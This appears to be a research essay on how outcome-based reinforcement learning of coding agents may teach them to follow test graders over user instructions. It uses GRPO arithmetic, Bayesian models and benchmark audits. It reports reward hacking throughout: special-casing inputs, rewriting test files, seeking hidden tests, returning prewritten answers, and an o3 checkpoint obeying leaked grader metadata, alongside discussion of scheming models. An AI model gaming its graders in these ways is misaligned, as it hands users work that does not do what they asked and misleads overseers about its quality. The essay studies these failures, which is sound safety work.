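# Why outcome-based reinforcement training teaches agents to treat graders as authoritative

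## What the agent reads and what it is rewarded for

An AI agent is a language model that reads a request, acts through tools such as a command line or a file editor, reads the results, and continues until it submits its work. Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The training is outcome-based when the score depends on the result and not on the steps that led to it. Coding is the usual setting because a computer can run a program and check what it does.

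Each task has an instruction, which is the written request and any constraints it states, and a grader, which is whatever turns the finished work into a score. Developers intend the two to match, and they often do. One argument is that training teaches the agent to follow the grader when the two conflict, and to use the instruction as evidence, sometimes weak, of what the grader will reward. Because this is a claim about what training changes, the most useful evidence compares one model at several points in its training, or after different kinds of training.

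### One training episode

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) describe the full loop in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly released model, on 7,249 tasks from public Python projects. Each task has a GitHub issue (a written description of a bug or a missing feature), a snapshot of the code, the fix the project adopted, and a set of tests.

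An episode is one attempt at one task. It starts with the text of the issue. The agent then issues a command, such as listing files or searching for a function, and the sandbox, an isolated computer, returns whatever the command printed. The agent edits a file, runs code, reads the error, and tries again. At step t, it has a history h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t), where each a is an action, each o is an observation, and o_0 contains the issue. The policy, written π(a_t | h_t), is the agent's learned rule for choosing the next action given that history. When the agent calls the submit command, the episode ends and the tests run on its final patch, the set of changes it made to the code. The reward is 1 if the patch passes the test suite and 0 if it fails, apart from a deduction for attempts that run too long.

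The update works by comparison. The current policy makes ten attempts at the same task, and the training software computes for each attempt i an advantage

A_i = (R_i − R̄) / (σ + δ)

where R_i is that attempt's reward, R̄ is the average over the ten, σ is their standard deviation, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If three attempts out of ten pass, each of the three gets an advantage of about +1.5 and each of the others about −0.65. The update then applies that one number to every token, or word fragment, that the agent produced in the attempt, and so makes the tokens of passing attempts more probable and those of failing attempts less so. If all ten attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. Together with an earlier round of ordinary fine-tuning on successful attempts, this procedure raised the model's success rate on SWE-bench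 Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, from 11% to 39%.

When a whole attempt gets a single reward, training reinforces everything the agent did in a passing attempt. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The software around an agent often responds to a malformed command with a hint and lets the agent continue. If the agent then passes the tests, the update strengthens the malformed command along with the repair. Training with one public recipe that did not penalise such commands collapsed after about eleven passes through its tasks. Similarly, if the agent breaks a constraint on its way to a passing patch and the tests do not check for it, the breach is reinforced by the same +1.5.

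### What does the scoring

Tests are the most common grader in published work on this kind of agent. The survey *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026) finds that most reinforcement learning methods in the field still rely on outcome rewards, typically a plain pass or fail.

The agent can run visible tests while it works, and its prompt may instruct it to. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) reproduces a system prompt that tells the agent to resolve the GitHub issue, gives it a tool for running the project's tests, and asks it to "verify with the test suite before submission". An agent that follows this instruction is already paying attention to something very similar to the grader.

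Hidden tests run where the agent cannot see them, usually after it submits. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for long coding projects, uses both visible and hidden tests. For a database program, the visible tests check SELECT, JOIN and GROUP BY one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them as a real user would. An agent that does much better on the visible tests than on the hidden ones has learned, or built, something narrower than the specification requires.

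Other graders are models. A reward model learns to predict which outputs people prefer, while a language-model judge reads the work and applies a written rubric. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), which reviews more than 50 papers, lists preference signals as a source of reward, along with test outcomes and other feedback from running the code. A language-model judge can read the instruction, so it can in principle check a constraint such as "keep the change small" that no test measures. But it can score only what it detects. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an older experiment in which people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping and earned the reward.

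The instruction enters the policy through o_0, but when the grader is a test suite, it is not used to calculate R. Suppose someone rewrote the issue to request a different feature and left the tests alone. Every possible patch would earn the same reward as before, and only the patches the agent is likely to write would change. The instruction affects the score only to the extent that someone built the grader to reflect it. In most tasks the grader does roughly reflect it, and an agent that ignored the issue would not know which bug to fix. Outcome-based training therefore gives the agent good reason to read instructions closely, and Bayes' rule can be used to work out how much weight they deserve.

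### The argument in five premises

1. Reward depends on the grader alone.
2. The grader and the instruction sometimes disagree in training.
3. The agent can detect or guess what the grader checks.
4. Training therefore favours acting on the grader where the two conflict.
5. The tendency carries over to new tasks.

Premise 1, that reward depends only on the grader, is nearly true by definition, since a grader is whatever produces the score. The grader could still be a judge who reads the instruction and takes off points for each broken constraint. Such a judge would disagree with the instruction less often, which challenges premise 2. An influence on the model that bypasses the score would undercut premise 1. For example, developers can mix in demonstrations of obedient behaviour, or add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model (a KL penalty), which helps preserve whatever tendency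 to follow instructions the model started with. Training doesn't always include either; Liu and colleagues, for instance, trained without a KL penalty.

Whether the grader and the instruction disagree is a factual question about each task. Liu and colleagues audited 17,861 coding tasks that had already passed the usual automatic check. On 5,351 of them, a plausible but wrong patch still earned full reward. On another 1,233, the tests required behaviour not described in the issue. Premise 2 would be false of a training set if every such task had been repaired or removed. Developers do try to do this. Golubev and colleagues, for example, dropped tasks that a language model had rated as having unclear issues or flawed tests. Such filtering makes disagreement rarer but is unlikely to eliminate it.

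An agent that can see the tests can easily find out what the grader checks. If the tests are hidden, it has to guess or look for them. Liu and colleagues found that an agent in an ordinary sandbox obtained the reference tests in 13 of 60 trials on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. They found no such cheating after they removed each project's later history and cut off network access. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, recommends filtering the agent's commands, partly to stop it from winning by sabotaging the test setup. However, Premise 3 can fail even with a leaky sandbox if the grader's faults are unpredictable. If the agent can't tell which tasks have bad tests, or in which direction those tests err, it has no better guide to the grader than the instruction.

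The argument depends mainly on premise 4, which requires two conditions that the first three premises don't establish. First, the policy must sometimes follow the grader where it disagrees with the instruction, because an update can strengthen only behaviour that appears in some attempt. Second, following the instruction must earn less reward in those cases. A loose test suite gives full reward to both the shortcut and the honest fix, so if all ten attempts in a group pass, the update doesn't favour the shortcut. But if the honest fix is hard, and seven honest attempts fail while three shortcuts pass, only the shortcuts get positive advantage. The pressure is stronger when the tests require something the instruction left out or forbade, because an agent that does exactly what the instruction says gets zero reward. Premise 4 would therefore be false of training in which nearly all the disagreement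 came from loose tests on easy tasks.

The step from training tasks to new tasks is the least secure. Reward selects behaviour on the training tasks, and many rules produce the same behaviour there. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case in which an agent that collected a coin at the right-hand end of every level had learned to run to the right. An agent with one trick for each familiar type of grader would have little to use on an unfamiliar one, and premise 5 would then be false. The premise could also hold in some settings and fail in others. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in ordinary chat a model may go by what tends to satisfy users, yet reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training.

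The argument grew out of a broader worry about future systems. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra introduced the phrase "training game" for a model using its understanding of how developers train it to score well. The same year Ngo and colleagues argued that a model with such understanding could behave as intended most of the time and exploit mistakes in its reward only where it predicted that nobody would notice. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, divided the models that play the training game by motive: some seek reward on the episode for its own sake, while "schemers" seek it as a means to power later. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for capable, goal-directed models trained with standard methods. This work mainly considered human feedback. The version about instructions and test suites is narrower, which lets researchers test it on existing models.

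### Habit, reasoning and motive

An agent may pass a bad test for different reasons, and people often confuse these reasons.

Reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend, may be habit. The companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. A model can do this without thinking about scoring at all. Alex Turner objected in 2022 that a model can earn reward reliably without having any concept of it, and his objection applies here.

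The agent may instead reason about the grader. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and lets beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. In one of their transcripts, a user asks for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata shows a grader that rewards even ones. The model, a late checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) of OpenAI's o3, reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4. Unlike a habit, reward-seeking behaviour would change if the agent came to believe something else about the grader. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task as described, such as speculation about hidden tests. Such reasoning does not by itself show that a model is reward-seeking,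 because the model can do plenty of it and then disregard its own conclusions.

An agent that seeks reward may not value it for its own sake. It might pursue the grader's approval to avoid modification or to gain influence later, and Højmark and colleagues count these cases as reward-seeking too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make several related motives plausible. These motives are hard to tell apart from behaviour in training, since a schemer may think about reward as often as a model that wants nothing else. A common reaction to the late o3 checkpoint was that it merely wanted reward on the episode. *A Toy Environment for Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replied that "we can't tell what it is", because almost any test that touched on reward led the model to speculate at length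 about what the testers wanted to see.

The five premises leave open what the agent would want the reward for. At most, they support the claim that it acts on its beliefs about the grader. They may not support even that, because a training run in which the first four premises all held could still produce an agent with only narrow habits.

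## How an instruction becomes evidence about the grader

Suppose an agent has read an instruction and looked through the code, and must now decide what to submit. Write x for the instruction, o for everything else the agent has observed, g for the grader, and R_g(a) for the score that grader g gives to action a. The action can be a single edit or a whole patch. The agent usually can't see g. But training tasks with similar instructions and similar surroundings come with some graders more often than others, and P(g | x, o) is the share that come with grader g. The average score of an action is then

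E[R | a, x, o] = Σ_g P(g | x, o) R_g(a)

and the policy that maximises expected reward picks

a*(x, o) = argmax_a Σ_g P(g | x, o) R_g(a).

The instruction appears only inside P(g | x, o), the probabilities over graders. If two instructions imply the same probabilities, the best policy can respond to both in the same way, even if following them would require different actions.

The formula also covers language-model judges and graders that the agent can change. A language-model judge reads the instruction x, so we let g stand for the judge together with the text it reads. The instruction is then strong evidence about g, because the agent and the judge have read the same words. If the agent can change the grader, for example by overwriting a test file, R_g(a) is the score after the change.

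Bayes' rule gives the weight of the evidence:

P(g | x, o) ∝ P(g | o) · P(x | g, o).

An instruction is evidence about which grader will do the scoring to the extent that it appears more often with one grader than with another. If it appears equally often with both, it provides no such evidence.

None of this requires the agent to think about graders. P(g | x, o) describes the training tasks, and a policy can match the optimum by following a rule as simple as "when a visible test contradicts the request, go with the test". *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives some reason to expect training to produce policies that act as if they had done the calculation. It argues that an agent with memory, trained for reward across many tasks, learns near-optimal strategies and behaves as though it had a probabilistic model of those tasks.

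Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the idea in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks in which the agent chose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. Each episode had 20 steps and drew new hidden parameters. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the exact Bayesian solution, and their internal states could be mapped closely onto the running totals used in that solution. However, these were small networks on problems chosen because the exact answer was computable. The gambling agents also saw their reward after every choice, whereas a coding agent's score affects it only by changing its weights. Anything a coding agent knows about a particular grader therefore has to come from earlier training or from what it observes during the episode.

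### When the instruction adds nothing

Conditional mutual information measures how much the instruction tells an agent that already knows o:

I(g; x | o) = H(g | o) − H(g | o, x).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If o includes the complete test file, and the agent knows that this file alone determines the score, then H(g | o) is zero. The instruction x can't reduce the uncertainty any further, so P(g | x, o) = P(g | o). In statistical terms, o screens off x from g.

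*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general version for decisions. It calls an observation "material" if taking it away lowers the best expected score the agent can get. An observation can't be material if it has no connection to the score once the agent knows its other observations and its own decision. In the paper's example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. If grades depend on the school but not on gender, the best predictor uses only the school. An earlier theorem in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) likewise shows that information independent of the payoff leaves expected utility unchanged.

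The same example shows that the user's wishes can still influence the agent when the instruction is screened off. Race affects which school an applicant attends, so it can influence the best prediction even though the predictor never observes it. Likewise, if whoever wrote the tests knew the user's wishes, those wishes can influence the agent through the tests, and the agent then does what the user wants without needing the instruction.

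The "adds nothing" claim also assumes an ideal agent that can work out for itself which patches pass. A real agent with the full test file may still need the GitHub issue to find the bug, but it then uses the issue as a hint about how to satisfy the grader, since the test file already shows what the grader checks. Everitt and colleagues' results also cover a single decision, while a coding agent makes many in one episode. Applying the results therefore requires treating the agent's later choices as already settled.

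### An example with rounding

Suppose an agent is told to write a function that rounds halves up, so that 2.5 becomes 3, but a visible test passes only if 2.5 becomes 2, the result of rounding halves to the nearest even number. In past conflicts of this kind, the visible tests set the score 90% of the time, and a hidden suite written from the instruction set it the other 10%. Following the tests therefore earns an average reward of 0.9 and following the instruction earns 0.1, so the policy that maximises reward returns 2.

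Without the visible test, the agent has only the instruction, which the hidden tests match 95% of the time. Rounding up, as instructed, earns 0.95 on average, while rounding to even earns at most 0.05, so the agent should follow the instruction closely.

To quantify the evidence, suppose half of all such tasks require rounding halves up and the other half require rounding them to the nearest even number. When the instruction and the visible test agree, returning 2 always scores 1.

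| | Visible test expects 2 | Hidden tests only |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward for returning 3 when asked to round up | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Expected reward for returning 2 when asked to round up | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Information the instruction gives about the grader | 0.05 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Average reward lost by never reading the instruction | 0 | 0.45 |

With the visible test present, the instruction is still evidence. Before reading it, the agent should put the chance that the score requires 3 at 5%. Reading "round halves up" doubles that to 10%, but the best action is the same at either probability. An agent can treat an instruction as weak evidence in this sense, by updating on it without changing what it does.

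The learning rule and the aim of maximising reward are the same in both columns. The columns differ in what the agent can see and how often the grader has rewarded following the instruction when it conflicted with the visible tests. The instruction is weak evidence because of these training conditions, not because of reinforcement learning as such. In this example, the best policy would have followed the instruction if the visible tests had set the score in fewer than half of past conflicts. A penalty for ignoring instructions would change that threshold. How common such conflicts are in real training sets is an empirical question.

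The example has so far allowed only two actions, but the argmax runs over everything the agent could submit. The agent could write a function that rounds halves up in general but returns 2 for the single input 2.5. That function passes the visible test, and it also passes the hidden suite unless the suite checks 2.5. If the suite checks 2.5 half the time, the special case earns 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, more than either honest reading. Nobody asked for this function, which is a familiar kind of reward hack. It earns more because it can pass under either of the two possible graders.

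The agent has a similar incentive to look for tests. If it relies on the instruction in the right-hand column, it earns 0.95. If it could read the hidden tests before submitting, it could earn 1. Everitt and colleagues define the value of information by adding the missing observation to the problem and checking whether the best attainable score rises. Here it rises by 0.05. So even when instructions are very reliable, a reward-maximising agent gains a little from finding the grader, provided that searching reduces its reward by less than that gain.

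### What one update does

The derivation describes a policy that already maximises reward. If training reaches such a policy, it does so through many small updates of the kind Golubev and colleagues used. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method they used, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the rounding task while the visible test sets the score. Two attempts satisfy the test against the instruction and score 1. The other six follow the instruction and score 0. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Leaving out the tiny constant in the denominator, the advantages are

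(1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 for each attempt that followed the test, and

(0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 for each attempt that followed the instruction.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with pass-or-fail rewards the whole update for one task reduces to

σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G,

where G is the number of attempts and k the number that passed. Each s is the direction in which to change the model's weights so as to make an attempt more likely, and s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the averages over passing and failing attempts. The update moves the model towards what the passing attempts had in common and away from what the failing ones had in common. In this group, the clearest difference between the two sets is that one followed the test and the other followed the instruction.

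The instruction still affects the update, because each s describes how to make an attempt more likely given the text the agent read, including the instruction. From this group, the agent learns only to return 2 when the request says "halves up" and a visible test expects 2. The arithmetic doesn't show whether this lesson generalizes to other requests and tests.

On the 10% of tasks where the hidden suite decides, six of the same eight attempts would pass, each with an advantage of +0.58, and two would fail, each with −1.73. σ is again 0.433, so the push is equally strong but in the opposite direction. Because the agent can't tell the two kinds of task apart, it gets about nine pushes towards the test for each push towards the instruction.

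One might expect the agent to end up following the test about 90% of the time. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give reason to think it would go all the way. They modelled GRPO with a grader that makes mistakes. If m is the probability that the policy takes the action the grader more often rewards, their equation can be written as

dm/dt = η (D / σ) m² (1 − m)²

where η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the reward, and D is the difference between the two actions' chances of reward. Here D = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. As long as D is positive, m keeps rising towards 1. The size of D affects only the speed. A grader that sided with the tests in 51% of conflicts would eventually produce the same policy as one that sided with them in 90%, though far more slowly.

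Rad and colleagues tested the prediction for correct and incorrect code by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial grading errors. Accuracy rose when the grader rewarded correct solutions more often than incorrect ones, and fell when it did the reverse. Applying this result to instructions and tests goes beyond their experiment. Their theoretical model also draws grading errors separately for each attempt, whereas a whole group shares one grader in the rounding example, but the sign of the effect is the same in both cases.

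### When the two specifications agree

Most training tasks presumably have no conflict of this sort. Suppose the instruction says to round halves up and the tests also expect 2.5 to become 3. Whether an attempt passes then depends on whether the agent wrote working code. The update has no term for the agent's reason, so an attempt that returned 3 because the user asked for it gets the same advantage as one that returned 3 because a test expected it.

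Højmark and colleagues argue that the central difficulty in measuring reward-seeking is that a model pursuing the grader's judgement and a model pursuing the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They add that more training tasks may not help. For example, training could include tasks where a visible test is misleading and the grader rewards following the instruction instead. Agents that habitually obey visible tests would lose reward, but an agent that correctly predicted what this grader rewards would follow the instruction and receive full reward.

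Even when the issue and the tests agree, working from one may succeed more often than working from the other. Suppose four of eight attempts run the tests and fix what fails, and three of these pass. The other four work from the issue alone, and two pass. The average advantage is +0.26 for attempts that used the tests and −0.26 for those that didn't. The update favours using the tests because doing so catches mistakes. A user would probably welcome this behaviour, and it isn't evidence of misplaced loyalty. But attention to something like the grader can grow during training even if the tests and the issue never conflict.

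### Actions the agent never tries

If the visible test sets the score and all eight attempts at the rounding task follow the instruction instead, all eight fail, and training doesn't make the agent more likely to follow the test. According to Bay and Yearick, all G attempts in a group get the same score with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that one attempt passes. If the agent follows the test in a quarter of its attempts, about 10% of groups of eight provide no training signal. If it does so in 1% of its attempts, about 92% provide none.

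In Rad and colleagues' equation, too, dm/dt is 0 when m is 0, so m stays there. With the same 90–10 grader, m grows about 400 times more slowly at m = 0.01 than at m = 0.5.

However, *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's final step gives every permitted sequence of tokens some positive probability, though many are too rare to turn up in practice. If an action has probability s, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^n. An action with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has less than a 0.1% chance of appearing in a group of eight attempts. Across 1,000 such groups, the chance is about 55%. A shortcut can therefore turn up during a long training run even though no short test of the starting model would have shown it.

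An action that is never sampled is never reinforced directly, but its probability can still change, because a model's behaviours share the same weights. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) tracked the model's top-ranked and lower-ranked candidates for each next token during training. The gap between them widened and the samples concentrated around the top candidate, so an alternative the agent doesn't try will often become harder to find. But shared weights could also make an untried action easier to find. For example, an agent that learns to special-case one input in a rounding task may become more likely to try the same trick on dates.

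*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on how much the starting behaviour matters. In its task, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test. Reward depends mainly on whether the test passes, so a model can earn it by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test. Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. The others got better at the puzzle, although cheating would have earned the same reward.

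Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, roughly 1.2% of which cheated. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Once reinforcement learning began, several started cheating within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a cheating rate of 96%, but Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test so that it passed everything, one of the tricks o4-mini had used, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without any examples, changed the target to a number it could reach. The reward was the same for all these models, so the differences must come from what each one was inclined to try and how well it could solve the puzzle honestly.

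*SimHack* (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems and found that a model's initial rate of hacking was not enough to predict when hacking would take off, because the timing also depended on the training recipe and chance. More attempts per problem made hacking take off sooner, as the formula for rare actions would suggest.

### The reverse inference

Bayesian reasoning about a flawed specification need not lead an agent towards the grader. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed an agent that treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. Let r̃ be the stated reward, r* the intended one, and M the environment the designer had in mind. They assume that

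P(r̃ | r*, M) ∝ exp(c · V),

where V is the average intended reward, r*, that an agent would collect in M by optimising r̃, and c expresses how competent the designer is. A designer is likely to choose a stated reward that produces good behaviour in the situations they considered. The agent inverts this with Bayes' rule to get a distribution over r*.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward for reaching a target while staying off the grass, with a map in mind that has no lava. The robot then has to cross a map that has lava. A robot that takes the stated reward literally may walk straight through the lava, since nothing penalises it. A robot that infers what the designer meant recognises that a reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the original map. The designer might have meant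 that reward, so the robot goes around the lava.

An outcome-trained agent uses the instruction to predict what the grader will reward, whereas an agent that tries to infer what the designer wants treats the reward as evidence. In the rounding example, the second agent would allow for human error in both the instruction and the visible test. Suppose both conventions are equally likely beforehand, people write the wrong convention in 2% of instructions, and they write the wrong expected value in 5% of tests. The odds that the user wants halves rounded up are (0.98 × 0.05) : (0.02 × 0.95), or about 2.6 to 1. The agent should therefore return 3, even if it is certain that the visible test will determine the score.

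Outcome-based training would not select this agent, because it would earn 0.1 on average in those conflicts, while an agent that followed the tests would earn 0.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues programmed the inference into their robot, so it didn't have to be learned through reward. They also had to program the robot's caution, because an agent that maximises expected reward over a range of possible reward functions acts as if their average were the true one, ignoring its uncertainty. Their robot instead chose the path with the best worst-case reward. This worked in a grid world with simple rewards, but they note that such a robot would also avoid unfamiliar good things, like a giant pot of gold. Their model of the designer also doesn't cover systematic mistakes, which a habitually careless test-writer would make.

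### Why real training may stop short

The formula for a* describes the best possible policy. The argument about graders requires only that training move the agent far enough toward this policy to change what it does in a conflict. Several things can prevent training from moving the agent that far.

One is a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the optimum for this kind of training. Writing R̄(a) for the expected reward from the formula at the start of this section, it is

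π*(a | x, o) ∝ π_ref(a | x, o) · exp(R̄(a) / β),

where π_ref is the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. The instruction now matters in two ways. It still affects R̄ as evidence about the grader, but it also affects π_ref, because the starting model already tends to do what it is told. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. That inference is about which outputs to produce. It happens through training and is separate from any belief about graders that the agent forms while working.

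Suppose the starting model follows the instruction in 95% of rounding conflicts. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy still follows it about 79% of the time, despite the 0.8 difference in expected reward. At β = 0.27 the split is about even, and at β = 0.1 the policy follows the tests more than 99% of the time. So a strong penalty can preserve obedience that the reward alone would remove, but a weak one preserves very little. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, although GRPO only approximates this objective and rescales its rewards, so that value isn't directly comparable to the ones here. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations set β to zero.

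GRPO doesn't exactly maximise average reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) showed that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves. This doesn't change which policy is best for a single type of task. It can matter when the model applies one habit to many types of task, because a few very easy or very hard types may then count for more than their share of the training set.

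Training also tends to strengthen what the starting model could already do. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of training, giving each thousands of attempts per problem. In six comparisons, the starting model had also solved at least 98% of the problems that the trained model solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, yet with 2,048 attempts both models solved every problem. If the same holds for conflicts between instructions and tests, training is more likely to make occasional lapses routine than to produce a new strategy for predicting graders.

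Finally, the optimum describes an agent that has learned the right frequencies for each kind of situation it can distinguish. A real agent may fail to distinguish a mistyped test from one that records a deliberate change of plan, or a 90–10 conflict from a 10–90 one. It will then apply one policy to the cases it confuses, and that policy will depend on which cases were more common in training and which it happened to explore.

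## Where training tasks and their graders disagree

In practice, conflicts between an instruction and a test, like the one in the rounding example, come mostly from the way developers collect coding tasks. A typical task reuses a past change to a public project, with the issue it addressed as the instruction and the project's own tests as the grader. The programmers wrote those tests to check that particular fix, and they may have settled details in conversations that the issue doesn't mention.

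Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, point out that before admitting a task, collections usually check only that the original code fails the tests and the project's own fix passes them. This shows that a full score is possible, but the tests may still reject a correct patch with a different design or accept a wrong one.

### Four kinds of disagreement

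Some tests are narrower than the instruction and reject work that follows it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the code checker pylint in which the issue is a request for Python type hints to appear in generated diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a patch without a function of that name fails immediately. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a report on rewards for coding agents, describes a five-word request for code to delete a dataset, with a test that passes only if the output message contains a particular typo.

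Other tests check less than the instruction requires, so wrong code can pass. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that requires a new cache layer but tests only the error paths. A read function that always returns false and a write function that does nothing would pass.

A test can also contradict the instruction. In another of Dan and colleagues' cases, the instruction specifies a function that takes an Element, but the graded test passes it a Document, a different kind of web-page object.

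Finally, an instruction can contain a constraint that no test checks. This is common for constraints on how the agent works, because the tests check only the final code. In a Django task in the Qwen report, the agent recalls being told that it doesn't "have to modify" the tests "in any way", and then creates a new file in the test directory. The wording is loose enough that this may not have been a breach, but a breach would not have lowered the agent's grade. Every task in the original SWE-bench Pro included an instruction not to edit tests. Dan and colleagues replaced that instruction with software that undoes such edits before grading, so an agent now gains nothing by making them.

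As premise 4 implies, when the grader contradicts the instruction, obeying the instruction loses reward. Weak tests and unchecked constraints favour disobeying only where that is easier. A narrow test usually leaves room to satisfy both the instruction and the grader, so it rewards agents for doing more than the instruction asks rather than for violating it. The boundaries between these cases aren't sharp, though. In a task from the security scanner vuls, the instruction told agents to fall back on the name of an application's directory. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample".

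### How often they occur

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It chose those 138 because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs, so they were more likely than average to be flawed. If the other 362 were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark's tasks would be flawed. On the other hand, three experts had already reviewed every task to remove unfair ones when OpenAI built the benchmark.

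Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. That total overstates how often tasks and graders disagree, because 247 of those tasks mainly had faults in the grading software or its environment. Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a public training set. They had models from two companies rate every check in the tests that fail before a fix and must pass after it, and they counted a suspected flaw only if the tests rejected a reasonable alternative patch. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined attempts used to train two open coding agents. The agents' developers had kept attempts that passed the tests, so the tests had acted as the reward.

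| Audit | Collection | Correct work rejected | Wrong work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SWE-bench Verified (benchmark) | 59% of 138 often-failed tasks | Not measured |
| Dan and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro (benchmark) | 21% of 731 tasks, leaving out faulty grading software | 5% of 731 tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-Gym (training set) | 55% of 2,001 tasks | 26% of 1,854 passing patches |
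| Rajan | SWE-smith (training set) | Not measured | 7% of 873 passing patches |
| Rajan | R2E-Gym (training set) | Not measured | 5% of 485 passing patches |

The last column mixes standards. Zhang and colleagues counted a patch as wrong if it broke something that had worked before. Rajan looked only at patches that differed from the reference fix, and counted those that gave a wrong answer on a case the issue describes. One of those patches detected the tests' random seeds and returned prewritten answers from a table. Models made most of these judgements. When two of Zhang's team checked 45 flagged tests by hand, they both agreed with 33 of the flags, so the 55% figure may be somewhat high.

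Outright contradiction best fits the argument about graders, but it is the rarest defect in Dan and colleagues' list, accounting for 15 of 731 tasks. Unstated requirements account for 141. A separate audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken. Engineers in that audit judged low-coverage tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the model-assisted review.

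Coding tasks may have fewer problems than tasks in most other areas. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major issues in 14.1% of coding tasks, compared with 25.7% of all tasks and 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks. Problems were more common where grading required finer judgement.

Benchmark audits are only indirect evidence of what private training data contain. The leading companies don't publish their training tasks, and the public training sets in the table may be cleaner or dirtier than theirs. Companies have a strong reason to clean their data, and *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay on why models keep gaming their graders, quotes an Anthropic researcher as saying that strengthening environments has been the company's main defence. But even careful review doesn't guarantee clean tasks. The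 same essay notes that about a third of the official answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, contained an error, although experts had reviewed it problem by problem.

### Which disagreements change the agent

A flawed task can affect an update only if some attempts at it pass and others fail. Zhang and colleagues examined this in three training runs of Qwen3.5-9B on 512 SWE-Gym tasks. Of the tasks that the starting model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes. They produced almost no learning because nearly every attempt at them continued to fail. The flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved made up 17% of the set and accounted for about a fifth of the groups of attempts that changed the model.

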